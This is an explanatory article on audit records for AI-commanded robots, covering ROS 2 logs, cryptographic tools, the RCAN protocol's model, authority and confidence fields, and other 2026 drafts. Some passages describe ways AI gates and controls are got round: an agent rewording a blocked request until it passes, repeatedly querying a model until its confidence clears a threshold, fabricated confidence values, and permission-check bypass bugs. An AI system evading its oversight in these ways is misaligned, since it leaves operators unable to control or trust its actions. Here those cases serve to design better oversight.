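# Recording which AI model authorised a robot's action, under what authority and with what confidence

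## What a robot command record would have to prove

A robot command record stores a single command to a machine, along with its source, the authority behind it and its outcome. For most of the history of industrial robots there was little need for such records, because an engineer wrote the robot's program in advance and anyone with a question about a movement could read it. An AI model composes the movement on the spot from a camera image and a sentence, and next month's version of the model may compose it differently. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the Warsaw firm Nomagic has already put a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, into its customers' warehouses. Its robots now stall for human help about half as often.

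Suppose that at 14:32:07 a warehouse arm receives a command to move a crate. The command has a reported confidence of 0.87, which is the model's or its software's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the command is to be right. This passes the site's confidence gate, a rule that blocks or escalates any command below a set threshold, here 0.85, so the arm moves. If the crate lands on somebody's foot, the integrator has to answer for it. The integrator is the firm that combined the robot, AI model and site equipment into a working system. RCAN's *The open protocol for AI-accountable robotics* (2026), the home page of a robot protocol with fields for model, authority and confidence, starts from a similar accident.

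### From the instruction to the motor

The command began with a person, say a shift supervisor who told the system to clear a loading bay. A planning model, usually a language model, turned that into steps, one of which was to move this crate. *Agentic Robotics* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the jobs that follow, using the example of a cup that has to go into a closed cabinet. Deciding to open the cabinet is task planning, finding a path for the arm is motion planning, and regulating the force of the grip is control. Language models output subgoals, plans, programs or calls to software tools, which other components must turn into movement. A vision-language-action model outputs the robot's actions directly, often in chunks covering several moments.

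Robot systems divide planning from movement at different points. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a single model first generates a short instruction in words, such as moving the gripper left towards the clothes, and then turns those words into motion. Hu and colleagues report a test in which OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra acted as a planner with no robot-specific training. It supplied only target positions for the gripper, and a conventional motion layer carried out the movement. Astra did best on simulated tasks that demanded understanding and worst where the motion had to be precise or dynamic. According to *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), the motion layer may calculate joint angles, check for collisions and run the low-level control. "The model moved the arm" can therefore mean that the model chose one ready-made action from a list or that it produced every joint motion itself.

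In this example, the warehouse has a planning model above a separate movement model. Software packs the movement model's output into a command message, together with identifiers and the figure 0.87. The message goes to the enforcement point, the component that checks a command and can refuse it before it reaches the motors. The enforcement point compares 0.87 with 0.85 and carries out any permission check. A controller then turns the accepted command into motor signals, repeatedly reading the joint positions and correcting the error, while the actuators (the motors and the gripper) do the physical work.

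One order from the supervisor might become six steps for the planner and hundreds of corrections for the controller. The record's designer has to decide which level counts as a command, and that choice determines what the confidence figure refers to. A figure of 0.87 could apply to the whole step "move the crate" or to half a second of arm motion.

### Five claims in one sentence

If asked about the crate, the integrator might answer that the model authorised the move at 14:32:07 with 87 per cent confidence. That answer combines five claims, and good evidence for one may not support another.

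A robot command record would first have to prove which model produced the command. If the command passed through two models, the record has to name both, and it has to give their versions as well as their product names, because suppliers change versions. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, observe that after a failure organisations often cannot reconstruct which version was live or who approved its release, because the details sit in experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They propose a chronological, tamper-evident ledger that links a model's technical history to the approvals behind it.

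The record would also have to show that the principal, the person or organisation on whose authority the command goes out, had granted that authority. An authorisation grant is a signed, limited and revocable permission for a named agent to do a named thing to a named machine. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes such a scheme for excavators, tested in simulation. The operator issues a mission contract, which lists the permitted regions, skills and limits, and a permission that expires and that the operator can withdraw. In one test, the researchers closed a dump site while the excavator was already carrying out an approved dump. When the system checked authority only at the start of the motion, up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil landed in the closed site. When a monitor rechecked authority every 10 milliseconds and brought the machine to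 a controlled stop, the most was 0.33 cubic metres. For the crate, the record would have to show that the grant was in force at 14:32:07 and remained so until the arm stopped.

A record can show that a command arrived with a confidence of 0.87 and which component computed that figure. Checking whether the figure is calibrated, meaning that about 87 in 100 commands marked 0.87 succeed, requires the outcomes of many such commands.

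"Authorised" also implies that the checks came before the movement. An entry the software wrote a second after the arm moved can look just like one it wrote beforehand. Even a check made beforehand can be out of date by the time the arm moves. Heydari Shahna and colleagues ran 552 attack cases against each of 14 gateway configurations. One configuration made every check at approval, but at dispatch it checked only that the approval token was genuine, unexpired and unused. It let 120 unauthorised motions through. The researchers' own gateway repeated the authority check at dispatch and compared the motion with the exact one approved, and it let none through.

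The record should also include earlier attempts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy, retries with different wording and gets a person's approval the second time. If the log holds only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy from the start or found a way round it. The equivalent for the arm would be a first proposal refused at 0.79 confidence, followed by repeated requests to the model until one came back at 0.87.

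The record would also have to prove that the movement happened. An executable command is no evidence that the robot finished the job, since an arm can follow its path perfectly and still leave the crate on the floor. Agent2Act, the control software in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), therefore stores the model's proposed actions, the issued commands and the observed outcomes separately. *ADF-EA* (2026), a system for checking what devices have actually done, likewise keeps a model's proposals apart from the authoritative state of the task, and accepts progress only on evidence of an effect.

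### Proposing and permitting

The word "authorised" in the integrator's answer causes the most trouble, because the model may not have the power to authorise anything. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (2026), which concerns cloud and edge computing, separates the rights to select an action, authorise it, carry it out with privileged access, and recover afterwards. A model may write a complete and workable plan that people or other software then approve and execute.

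*Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that separates planning a robot's actions from commanding the robot to perform them. A language model planned the actions, but only a deterministic program, the Robot Orchestrator, could send commands. Just before each action, the orchestrator checked that the robot had the required skill, that the arguments were valid and matched the user's request, that this was the next permitted step, that the robot's current state allowed it, and that any value missing at planning time had since arrived. The researchers varied the planner's knowledge and the enforcement independently, on a simulated drone and ground vehicle and on a real humanoid and four-legged robot. Without enforcement, a planner with the full list of skills and rules in its prompt still produced invalid dispatches more than 20 per cent of the time. The rate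 was zero with the orchestrator in place.

Part of the reason is that a ground vehicle's destination may not exist until the drone has finished its search, so even a well-briefed planner can't check it beforehand. Liu and colleagues also found that better-informed planners could shift from easily caught inventions to plausible wrong actions, such as substituting a real location for the one the user had named. In a warehouse, the equivalent would be a valid command to move the wrong crate.

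The line between proposing and permitting can be thin. If the supervisor's grant covers every crate in the bay, and the enforcement point only compares a number from the model's side with 0.85, the model comes close to deciding for itself. A site can also have a second model approve what the first one proposes. In both cases, though, the power comes from whoever set up the arrangement, and a record that names only the model leaves that party out. "Authorising model" here means the model whose output became the command under a principal's grant, not the source of the permission. Where another model approved the command, the record should name that model separately.

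### What an ordinary robot log holds

Many robots run on ROS 2, an open-source framework for robot software. Its current long-term release, Lyrical Luth, came out in May 2026 and is supported until May 2031, according to Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!* The robot's programs exchange messages on named channels, and a standard tool records them. ROS 2's *Rosbag2* documentation describes a recording as "simply a file full of timestamped messages".

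For the crate, the central message might well be the standard one for moving an arm along a path. ROS's *FollowJointTrajectory* defines its goal, feedback and result. The goal holds the trajectory and the permitted tolerances. The feedback holds the desired position, the actual position and the difference between them, along with the common ROS header, which ROS's *Header* defines as a time and a coordinate frame. The result holds a code for success or for a particular fault, such as a joint that strayed too far from its path. Neither definition has a field for the model, the principal or the confidence. MCAP, the default file format for new recordings according to Foxglove's *MCAP as the ROS 2 Default Bag Format*, does not add these fields either. For each message, it stores only a channel number, an optional sequence number, the time of recording, the time of publication and the data.

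An ordinary recording is therefore fairly good evidence about the arm's joints but almost no evidence about who or what commanded their movements. An integrator can add that information privately, since ROS 2 lets developers define their own message types and MCAP has room for free-form labels and values. But there is no standard place where an outside investigator could expect to find it.

Nian and colleagues prove that if a machine-checkable rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant log entry, no one can determine from the log whether the rule was followed, however many events it contains. For example, a site cannot use a log of ten million joint positions to show that it followed the rule "Nothing below 0.85 moves without a person's approval", because the log records neither the model's confidence nor the person's approval.

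Ordinary recordings also have limits as evidence. Rosbag2 discards messages that arrive while the recorder is paused. In snapshot mode, it keeps only the latest messages in memory and writes them to disk on request. Timestamps can come from a simulated clock, and MCAP allows them to count from when the robot started up, so a recorded time may not match the actual time of day. MCAP's optional checksums catch accidental damage, but anyone who edits the file can compute new ones.

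### The cryptographic tools

Most of the tools proposed for stronger records build on the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest. Changing 0.87 to 0.84 in the crate's record would produce a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two records with the same digest. Computing a digest requires no secret, so anyone who has the record can do it.

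A keyed hash, or HMAC, mixes in a secret key. For a key K, a record m and a hash function H, the check value is

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ a) ‖ H((K ⊕ b) ‖ m)),

where K is first brought to a standard length, a and b are fixed constants, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit and ‖ joins them end to end. To verify the value, the recipient computes it again with the same key, which means that whoever can verify it can also forge it. The excavator gateway of Heydari Shahna and colleagues seals its one-use approvals with a secret-key check value of this general kind, covering digests of the action, the exact motion and the mission contract.

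A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to make the check value. Anyone with the public key can verify that value but cannot produce a new one. If the enforcement point signed its decision about the crate, an insurer could check the signature without holding any of the site's secrets.

A hash chain links records in order. Each digest covers the new record and the digest before it:

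dₙ = H(dₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ).

If someone alters record 500, its digest no longer matches the one included in record 501. The mismatch is detectable unless that person also recomputes every later link.

A transparency log is an append-only log, either public or held by a third party, that can prove it contains a given record. It usually arranges digests in a tree. The log hashes records in pairs, then hashes the pairs of digests, and so on up to a single digest at the top, which the operator signs and publishes. Proving that the crate's record is among a million others takes only about twenty digests, the ones along the route from that record to the top. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

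A trusted timestamp comes from an outside authority with a reliable clock. The site sends only a digest of the record, so the authority never sees the record. The authority adds the time to the digest, signs the two together and returns the result. If the time is 14:32:06, the record existed by then, a second before the arm received its command.

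## The RCAN specification and its record of model, authority and confidence

RCAN is an openly licensed protocol for sending commands to robots. Its log entries have fixed fields for the model, the principal and the confidence. Sources differ on what the acronym stands for. *AI Decision Accountability at the Protocol Layer* (2026), the RCAN Working Group's brief for standards committees, expands it as Robot Communication and Addressing Network. In the index to RCAN version 3.2.2 the A stands for Autonomy, and in OpenCastor's *RCAN Protocol* it stands for Authentication.

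### One maintainer and one registered robot

Craig Merry designs and maintains the RCAN specification. According to the Robot Registry Foundation's *About the Foundation*, Merry is a software engineer and robotics hobbyist who built a small Raspberry Pi robot called Bob and found no independent body to register it with. RCAN grew out of the registration system Merry built instead. Merry also wrote OpenCastor, the open-source robot software that serves as RCAN's reference implementation.

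Merry hopes to hand the specification over to the proposed Robot Registry Foundation. The foundation's *Draft Founding Charter* (2026) proposes a ten-seat board representing manufacturers, standards bodies, universities and civil society. Until the foundation becomes a legal entity and elects that board, Merry chairs the foundation and decides any change to the specification that reviewers can't agree on within 21 days.

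RCAN's documents conflict on the dates and contents of the early versions. RCAN's *Changelog* (2025) dates version 1.0 to January 2025 and version 1.2 to November 2025, while RCAN's *SDK Compatibility Matrix* (2026) pairs version 1.0 with OpenCastor software from February 2026. The matrix also places section 16, which covers AI accountability, in version 1.1, but the roadmap on RCAN's home page places it in version 1.2.

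New versions then followed quickly. OpenCastor's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the software adopted versions 1.3 to 2.2 within March 2026, two of them on the same day. On 26 March, ContinuonAI's *RCAN v2.1* (2026) announced the first release to break compatibility, which had robots sign a list of their software with Ed25519, a common signature algorithm. The next day, version 2.2 replaced Ed25519 with ML-DSA-65, an algorithm meant to withstand quantum computers, and version 2.3 later restored Ed25519 alongside it. These dates are hard to reconcile with the draft charter, which provides for thirty days of public comment before any breaking change.

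Version 3.0 made the newer signatures compulsory and added forms for European compliance. Version 3.2, from April 2026, lets one robot's description list several alternative software systems, each with its own model settings. The index has since reached 3.2.2. The project's Python kit, the library developers use to send RCAN messages, is numbered separately from the specification and has reached release 3.7.0. The kit's page describes a new Appendix C to the specification, with optional checks on records of gate decisions.

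Hardly anyone seems to use RCAN. RCAN's *The Open Standard for Robot Safety* and *Wire any robot to Claude*, from its sister project ROBOT.md, both show one registered robot. The registry had five entries in mid-March 2026, before OpenCastor wiped its data and registered the robot Bob again. The count alone is weak evidence, because a firm can run RCAN on a private network without registering its robots. The roadmap is stronger evidence, because it lists "zero production consumers" at the time as one reason a breaking change in version 3.1 was acceptable.

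### The path of a command

Every RCAN robot has an address that looks like a web address and names a registry, a manufacturer, a model and a device. The warehouse arm's address might be rcan://depot.lan/acme/arm/7c1e09b4. RCAN's *§21 Robot Registry Integration* distinguishes this address, which the robot's operator assigns, from the registration number, a worldwide unique number issued by a registry.

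RCAN's *§2 Role-Based Access Control* defines seven roles that set what people and machines are permitted to do. A signed access token contains the sender's role. A guest (level 1) can only look at the robot's status and chat with it. The shift supervisor would probably be an operator (level 2), who can drive the motors for up to two hours before renewing the session. Level 2.5 is for users who lend out the robot's idle computing power. An admin (level 3) can change the configuration, and a creator (level 5) can override safety settings. The other two roles are for machines, with level 4 for robots that command other robots and level 6 for controllers that command whole fleets.

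RCAN's *§6 Safety Invariants* fixes the order of the checks. When the crate command arrives, the robot's software verifies the token, then the role and its permissions, then the number of recent commands from that sender. It then scans any plain-language instruction for text planted to hijack the model. The command must next pass the confidence gate and then the human approval gate, if the site has set one for this kind of action. The software then writes the log entry before passing the command to the driver, the code that operates the motors, so an RCAN entry is a pre-execution record.

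The integrator sets up a confidence gate in the robot's configuration file by naming a type of permission, a minimum confidence and what to do when a command falls short. RCAN's *§16 AI Accountability* offers three choices. "Block" stops the command and returns an error. "Escalate" sends the request to the next model up, for instance from a fast movement model to a slower planner, and blocks it if there is no higher model. "Allow" lets the command through and logs that it bypassed the gate. A command with no confidence figure gets the same treatment as one that scored too low.

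### The record for the crate

If the integrator follows section 16 and fills in every field, the entry for the crate looks roughly like this. The names are invented, and the time, 14:32:07 UTC on 4 June 2026, is written as milliseconds since the start of 1970.

```json
{
  "principal": "supervisor@depot.example",
  "ruri": "rcan://depot.lan/acme/arm/7c1e09b4",
  "timestamp_ms": 1780583527000,
  "message_id": "c41d7e02",
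  "event": "COMMAND",
  "outcome": "ok",
  "ai": {
    "provider": "example-robotics-ai",
    "model": "crate-mover",
    "model_version": "2026-05",
    "layer": "reactive",
    "confidence": 0.87,
    "inference_latency_ms": 180,
    "thought_id": "th_5b21e0",
    "escalated": false
  },
  "delegation_chain": [],
  "watermark_token": "rcan-wm-v1:5e0c7a91d3b84f26a1907c3de84b52f6"
}
```

Every command's entry must include the principal, the robot's address, the time, the message number and the outcome, whether or not an AI model was involved. The software writes the entry before the arm moves, so "ok" means only that the command passed the checks, not that the crate arrived.

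The "ai" block must include the provider and the model. The model's name can be the one the provider returned or the one the site configured, and these can differ. The example robot in RCAN's version 1.2 text runs a Qwen model with seven billion parameters and switches automatically to a smaller Llama model when its quota runs out. If the software copies the name from the main settings, the record could credit Qwen with a command that came from Llama. The working group's brief requires the log to show such a switch and the reason for it, but section 16 has no field for either.

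The version and layer are only recommended. The layer is either the model's place in the robot's hierarchy ("reactive", "fast" or "planner") or the name of an agent. OpenCastor's two-model arrangement puts a vision-language-action model or a small language model at the reactive level, and sends anything under 0.60 confidence to a planner such as Claude. The warehouse also has two models, but the block can record only one. It would name the movement model and omit the planner that decided to move this crate.

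Confidence may be "self-reported or harness-computed", where the harness is the software around the model. The record has no field to distinguish a 0.87 that the model wrote in its answer from a 0.87 that a program derived from the model's internal probabilities. If no figure is available, the software must omit the field rather than enter 1.0. This rule is sensible because a default of 1.0 would let every unscored command through every gate.

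The latency is the time the model took to answer. The thought identifier points to a fuller record of the model's decision. "Escalated" is true if the command came from a higher model after a lower one fell short.

The entry lacks some of the information an integrator would need to defend the move. It includes the 0.87 but not the 0.85, so the integrator would also have to produce the configuration file as it stood that afternoon. It identifies the supervisor but omits the supervisor's role and the permission that covered this job, so its evidence of authority is little more than a name. It also doesn't mention a crate. In section 16's main sample, the action appears only in the separate thought record, though a later sample, in the part on watermarks, adds it to the entry.

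### Asking a person first

A site can also require a person's consent for certain types of action, whatever the model's confidence. The configuration lists the action types, the time allowed and the channels for the request; the sample in version 1.2 gives the approver thirty seconds and uses WhatsApp. When a command matches a listed type, the software holds it and sends a PENDING_AUTH message with the command's number, the type of action, a readable description and the time limit. The approver replies with an AUTHORIZE message containing the command's number and either "approve" or "deny". If the approver approves, the command goes ahead and the software logs both messages. If the approver denies it, the software drops the command, returns an error and logs that too.

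Section 16 contradicts itself about what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. In its numbered sequence, the software drops a command that has timed out. A few lines later, the integrator may set the timeout to "allow", and the command then goes ahead with a flag in the record, even though no supervisor has approved it.

A more serious problem is that section 16 calls for approval from an "owner (level 4)" or a creator. Version 2.1 abolished the owner role and moved its rights to the admin, at level 3. Level 4 now belongs to robots that command other robots, so software that checks the level number would reject a human admin's approval and accept another robot's. An AUTHORIZE message needs only the "control" permission, which the sample robot token in section 2 includes. Section 2 does instruct developers to translate "owner" into "admin", so a developer who has read both sections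 would probably get this right, but one working from section 16 alone could build a human approval check that a robot can pass.

RCAN's approval rules are also rather loose. The excavator gateway of Heydari Shahna and colleagues tied each approval to one exact motion and checked the authority again at dispatch. In RCAN, the reply refers to a message number. Section 6 lists checks on token and role before the wait for approval, but no second check after it. The brief requires each approval to expire and work only once, but section 16 lacks that rule.

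### Thoughts, hops and watermarks

The thought record contains the instruction the model received, a snapshot of its context, the action it chose, its confidence and its reasoning. In the crate example, an investigator could use the record to learn which crate the model meant. Anyone with permission to view the robot's status can open the record, but only those who can change the configuration can see the reasoning, so that ordinary operators can't use it to extract the prompt. Section 16 recommends keeping this log but doesn't require it.

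The delegation chain covers commands that one robot passes to another on a person's behalf. If the supervisor had told a mobile robot at the dock to get the crate moved, and that robot had commanded the arm, the chain would have two hops. Under RCAN's *§12 — Command Delegation and Chain of Custody*, each hop contains the sender's address, the human's identity, a time, the permissions it passes on and a signature. The arm must reject a chain of more than four hops. It must also verify every signature, confirm that the supervisor has the right permission on this arm, and check that no hop widens the permission or is older than the limit, which is one hour by default.

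Section 12 requires proof of a human behind every command, so a robot's command with no chain is supposed to fail. But section 2 lets a level 4 robot command its peers with no human principal in the loop, using a token that an admin issued earlier. The two rules are compatible only if the admin's token counts as the first hop in the chain, and neither section specifies that it does.

OpenCastor's changelog listed delegation chains as done on 17 March 2026. Twelve days later, its post *Closing 17 RCAN v2.2 compliance gaps in one sprint* (2026) reported that the delegation chain field had been in the specification but missing from the software's message class. The sample hop in that post has a sender, a scope and a time, but no human or signature.

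The chain also records only people and robots. When a planner passes the supervisor's order to a movement model inside the same system, the chain stays empty, as it does in the crate's record.

The last line of the record is the watermark token, which marks the command as the work of an AI. The software joins the robot's registration number, the thought identifier and the time, then computes a keyed hash of them with the robot's private signing key as the secret. It keeps the first 16 bytes and writes them as 32 hexadecimal digits after a fixed prefix. The calculation doesn't include the model's name, the action or the confidence. The token is compulsory from conformance level 2 upwards, which in practice makes the nominally optional thought identifier compulsory there too.

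Each robot must also provide a public page where anyone with a token can look up the full log entry without logging in. This seems inconsistent with the thought log, which requires a permission to see even the basic facts.

### Compulsory in one text, optional in another

The working group addressed its March 2026 brief to the committees that write robot safety standards. According to the brief, every audit record for an AI command must include the provider, model, confidence, latency, thought identifier and escalation flag. Operators must also set confidence thresholds, and software must reject any command that falls below them.

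Section 16 is much less strict than the brief. It says that software "should" include the "ai" block, which in technical standards means that a developer may leave it out for a good reason. Developers "may" provide gates, so gates are optional, and RCAN's *Safety Conformance* likewise lists confidence gates as recommended. This wording was already in the version 1.2 text, last updated on 6 March 2026, and it remains in section 16 under version 3.2.2. The latest Python kit does not make the requirements stricter either, since RCAN describes the new Appendix C as informative and its checks as optional. A conforming robot therefore does not have to record its model or gate on confidence, although a committee member who had read only the brief would think both were required.

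The brief's version also gives developers an incentive to make up a confidence figure when their model produces none, because every record must include one. Section 16 handles that case better, with an instruction to leave the field out.

RCAN's *Safety Architecture* page goes further than the brief and says there is "no path" by which a model can dispatch a low-confidence command to manipulate an object. Section 16 allows at least two, because the integrator can set no gate or set one to "allow". The claim holds at a site that has declared a gate for that type of action and set it to block or escalate. Even there, section 16 does not limit how often the software may query the model again until it returns a higher confidence score. Section 6 requires a log entry for blocked commands, so the first attempt at 0.79 should be on record, but no field links it to the attempt that passed.

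The sample thresholds vary as well. The safety page sets 0.90 for manipulation, which would have stopped the crate command at 0.87. OpenCastor's threshold for control commands is 0.75, which the crate command would have passed. Under section 16, a command fails only if its confidence is below the minimum, so a command at exactly 0.85 passes a gate of 0.85. According to RCAN's changelog, however, the gate in the project's software rejects values exactly at the threshold. The safety page also sets a threshold of 0.50 for emergency stops. Taken literally, that would block a stop with a confidence of 0.49, whereas the Python kit's rule is that nothing blocks an emergency stop.

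Other, smaller differences would cause problems for software. The model's name is under "ai.model" in section 16 and under "ai_block.model_id" on the safety page, so an investigator's search tool built for one would not find the name in the other. Section 16 puts the gates under "agent" in the configuration file, while the safety conformance page puts them under "brain", so a robot that checked only "agent" would miss any gate the integrator had placed under "brain". The safety page's sample watermark has 16 digits, but section 16 requires 32, so the sample would fail section 16's format check.

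Buyers could also misread the conformance levels. Level 3 means "AI-Accountable" in RCAN's *Conformance Test Suite v1.2*, but in the foundation's draft charter it refers to cooperation between registries. The project acknowledges that manufacturers assert their own level and states that conformance is not certification.

### What a protocol can enforce

According to Merry's project, these checks belong in the protocol because a safety filter around the model only examines what the model generates. The filter doesn't control when or where a command is sent, so it might approve a harmless-looking instruction that then goes to the wrong motor. If the check is part of the message path, every command has to pass it, whichever model or application it came from, even if the application is badly configured.

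The brief also draws on the history of self-driving cars. Google had them on public roads by 2009, but the standard defining levels of driving automation didn't appear until 2014. By then, companies and regulators had each invented their own terms, and investigators and courts had to deal with the confusion. A common format for robots would let an assessor query robots from different makers in the same way. This is a good reason to agree on the fields early, but it has little bearing on where the checks should run.

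The argument for a check between the model and the motors is also sound, but the check has to be a running program. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, such a program cut invalid commands to zero. RCAN is a specification, and the project's front page describes it this way: "It does not enforce. It does not run. It specifies." Enforcement requires a separate gateway, which has to be the only route to the motors. Where a site has neither such a gateway nor robot software with one built in, ROBOT.md states that "no safety claim attaches to it".

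OpenCastor's history shows how much the protocol's safeguards depend on that software. On 14 March 2026 its developers converted 18 hardware drivers so that their commands would automatically go through the safety layer. Six days later they fixed a way round the signature check and a "None-principal scope skip", apparently a flaw that let a command with no principal avoid the permission check. Such bugs are normal in young software, but each gave commands a way to reach the motors that the protocol's text could not block. Version 1.2 of the specification also defines a step in robot scripts that sends a raw action straight to the driver.

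The harder objection is that the protocol carries only the values that the robot's software supplies. In the opening example in the Python kit, the developer's program sets the confidence to 0.91, checks whether 0.91 is enough to pass the gate, and then writes a log entry with the model's name and a statement that safety checks approved the action. All of those values come from the developer's own code. A program that put 0.99 on every command would pass any gate set at 0.99 or lower, and its records would show nothing wrong. In section 16, the model's identity is a string of text, and a signature on it shows only which robot's key signed it, although the front page advertises model identity as "provable, not claimed".

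Section 16's sample record happens to illustrate the problem. It is timestamped 28 February 2025 but names a model version from February 2026. A format check would accept the record because every field has the right type.

The fields are still useful. If an integrator fills in a model's name, an investigator can check it against the provider's billing or server logs. Many of the failures that Ojewale and colleagues describe, where nobody can say which version was live, involve no dishonesty, and software that copies the name and version from each of the provider's replies would help in those cases. An investigator could also check the site rule that nothing below 0.85 moves without a person's approval, by looking for commands that went ahead below 0.85 with no matching AUTHORIZE message. An ordinary robot log doesn't contain enough information to do this.

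The check works only if the optional parts are present, so an integrator who wanted to rely on RCAN would have to require the "ai" block by contract, set both gates to block, take the model's name from the provider's reply, and add a field for the threshold.

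## Other specifications that record authority more fully than the model

RCAN's record covers the model in more detail than the authority behind the command. Several other designs from 2026 tie a command to one or more signatures, or to a certified identity, but record little or nothing about the model that composed it.

None of these designs is an adopted standard. Most are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can post with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Each draft expires after six months unless its author replaces it. The drafts below are individual submissions that no IETF working group has adopted.

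### The Command Authority Envelope

*Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions* (Morrison and Whiteside, 2026) proposes a signed envelope that travels with every command an AI agent sends to industrial equipment. It is intended for power grids, water plants and factories, where common control protocols trust a command largely because of where on the network it came from. An enforcement point on the path to the equipment checks the envelope and refuses the command if any required part is missing, expired, revoked or impossible to verify.

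For the crate, the envelope would start with the identity of the agent, the software that issued the command. The agent signs its request with a key that the enforcement point can check independently. The envelope must also identify the principal, here the shift supervisor, with a reference that a verifier can look up, so a bare text string isn't enough.

The supervisor must also have signed an authorisation grant that names the arm, the permitted verb ("move"), the agent and an expiry time. The record refers to the grant by its digest, so an investigator can tell which grant was in force at 14:32:07. Even if the grant is broad, the enforcement point must still check that it covers this command to this arm.

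The next part is a named person's approval of the exact command, which Morrison and Whiteside call the "binding moment". The approver signs a digest of the command, so an approval for one crate cannot release another. A message that reports an approval does not count as approval without that signature. The last part is an audit record that links all of this to the arm and the time. The site enters the record in a transparency log, which returns a receipt.

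A command's risk class determines how much of this it needs. Observe commands read data and need only the agent's identity and an audit record. Adjust commands make changes within limits the site has already judged safe, and also need the principal and the grant. State-change commands are any that have consequences for safety or reliability, and they need all five parts, including human approval. The site assigns the classes from its own hazard analysis. Moving a crate inside a fenced cell would probably count as Adjust, with approval recommended but not compulsory. If people walk through the loading bay, the same move looks more like a State-change, and a person would have to approve it.

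The confidence figure of 0.87 is not used in this process, and the envelope has no field for confidence or for the model. If the integrator replaced the movement model but kept the agent's key, the envelopes would not show the change. An agent may attach a machine-written rationale to the audit record, which is the closest thing to a place for the model's name or score.

### Used approvals and unknown outcomes

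Each approval works only once, so the enforcement point has to keep a list of used approvals that survives a restart. Otherwise, an attacker could reuse an old approval by switching the power off and on. The list also fails if two gateways can both command the arm, because neither has a record of the approvals the other has accepted. Morrison and Whiteside therefore require the site to assign each machine to a single enforcement point or refuse the command.

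If the enforcement point releases the crate command and then loses contact with the arm, it must record the outcome as "unresolved", because the crate may or may not have moved. Morrison and Whiteside think recording a refusal would be worse than recording a success, because a refusal implies that nothing reached the machine. The enforcement point must not resolve the outcome by asking the agent what happened. A retry counts as a new command with a new envelope, and if the command is a State-change, a person has to decide again.

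This improves on RCAN's "ok", which means only that a command passed its checks. Morrison's July 2026 revision had no such outcome, and Iman Schrock, who develops a related approval protocol called EMILIA, pointed out the gap before the August revision.

The timing of the audit record is less clear. The envelope must contain the record, with its log receipt, before the enforcement point accepts the command, but the record is also supposed to state whether the outcome was unresolved, which nobody can know at that point. An implementer would presumably need one entry before the movement and another after it, but the draft describes only one.

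Morrison and Whiteside acknowledge several other weaknesses. A compromised agent with a valid grant can do anything the grant covers. An approver may sign after seeing a screen that convincingly shows the wrong action. Revoking a grant cannot recall a command already sent to the machine, whereas the excavator monitor of Heydari Shahna and colleagues rechecked authority during the motion and could stop it.

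The design suits a site that loses its internet connection. The enforcement point can check everything against stored copies of the keys, the approver lists and the log's state. Each copy has a declared maximum age, and the enforcement point refuses commands once a copy is older than that. Logging new commands while offline would presumably require a transparency log inside the site.

Products can't exchange envelopes yet because the draft doesn't define how to encode an envelope's five parts as one message. Some components have working code. Schrock's team reports versions of EMILIA in three programming languages that agree on 193 test cases, and an outside developer's version passes some of them.

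### The Agent Audit Trail

*Agent Audit Trail*, by Raza Sharif of the firm CyberSecAI (Sharif, 2026), defines a general format for AI agents' log records, with twelve compulsory fields. Four of them identify the record and link it to its session and to the previous record. The other eight hold the time, the agent, the version of its software, its trust level, the type of action, the action's details, its outcome, and whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action.

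That list includes neither the principal nor the model. An investigator would learn which agent moved the crate but not on whose behalf, unless the integrator had added that detail. The model's name goes in an optional field, "model_id". Every record must contain a software version, but it is the agent's and may stay the same when the model changes.

Confidence is also optional, and only records of decisions have a defined place for it. A separate optional field, "risk_score", holds the agent's own estimate of how risky the action is, from 0 to 1. Neither figure can be calculated from the other. In Sharif's worked example, an agent approves a £500 payment with confidence 0.97 and risk 0.12. A movement model could likewise be 0.87 confident in its command whether the crate held cushions or acid, although moving acid would be riskier.

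For the warehouse, the format has two advantages over RCAN's. A decision record can name the policy that governed it, so the integrator could point to the version of the site's rules that set the threshold at 0.85. The format also supports two models, since the planner can log that it delegated the job and the movement model's software can keep its own trail. The main drawback is that Sharif, for privacy, allows the records to hold only digests of inputs and outputs. An investigator would need the original command from another system to find out which crate the model meant.

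Sharif's March 2026 revision didn't require software to write a record before the action. Implementers complained that a log written afterwards could satisfy the format without showing that any check had prevented anything. The August revision requires a pre-execution record whenever an agent's decision ends in denial or escalation to a person. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it also requires one before any action that changes something outside the system. Moving the crate would then produce two linked records. "Success" would mean in the first that the arm had permission to move, and in the second that it had moved the crate.

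The label "pre_execution" is still only the recorder's claim that the record was made before the action. In Sharif's own example, a record of a call to a sanctions-screening service carries this label but also gives the call's duration as 145 milliseconds, which could not have been measured until the call ended. A trusted timestamp would help, and Sharif recommends one at the higher trust levels. Sharif estimates that getting one takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, compared with about 2 for hashing and signing the record. That delay is acceptable for a whole crate move, but awkward for a model that issues a new command every half-second.

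An agent that keeps its own log can leave things out. From trust level L2 upwards, where an outside authority has vouched for the agent's identity, Sharif recommends that a separate component such as a gateway write the records and sign them with its own key. However, under the draft's instructions for checking a log, the verifier uses the agent's public key, so a verifier who followed them literally would reject every record signed by an independent gateway.

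### HDP-P and actions that cannot be undone

The New Zealand firm Helixar designed HDP-P (Human Delegation Provenance, Physical) specifically for robots. As Helixar Labs' *HDP-P* (2026) explains, a person signs in advance a token that sets out what a robot may do, and software between the model and the motors checks each command against it. Helixar has published HDP-P itself but has not yet submitted it to the IETF.

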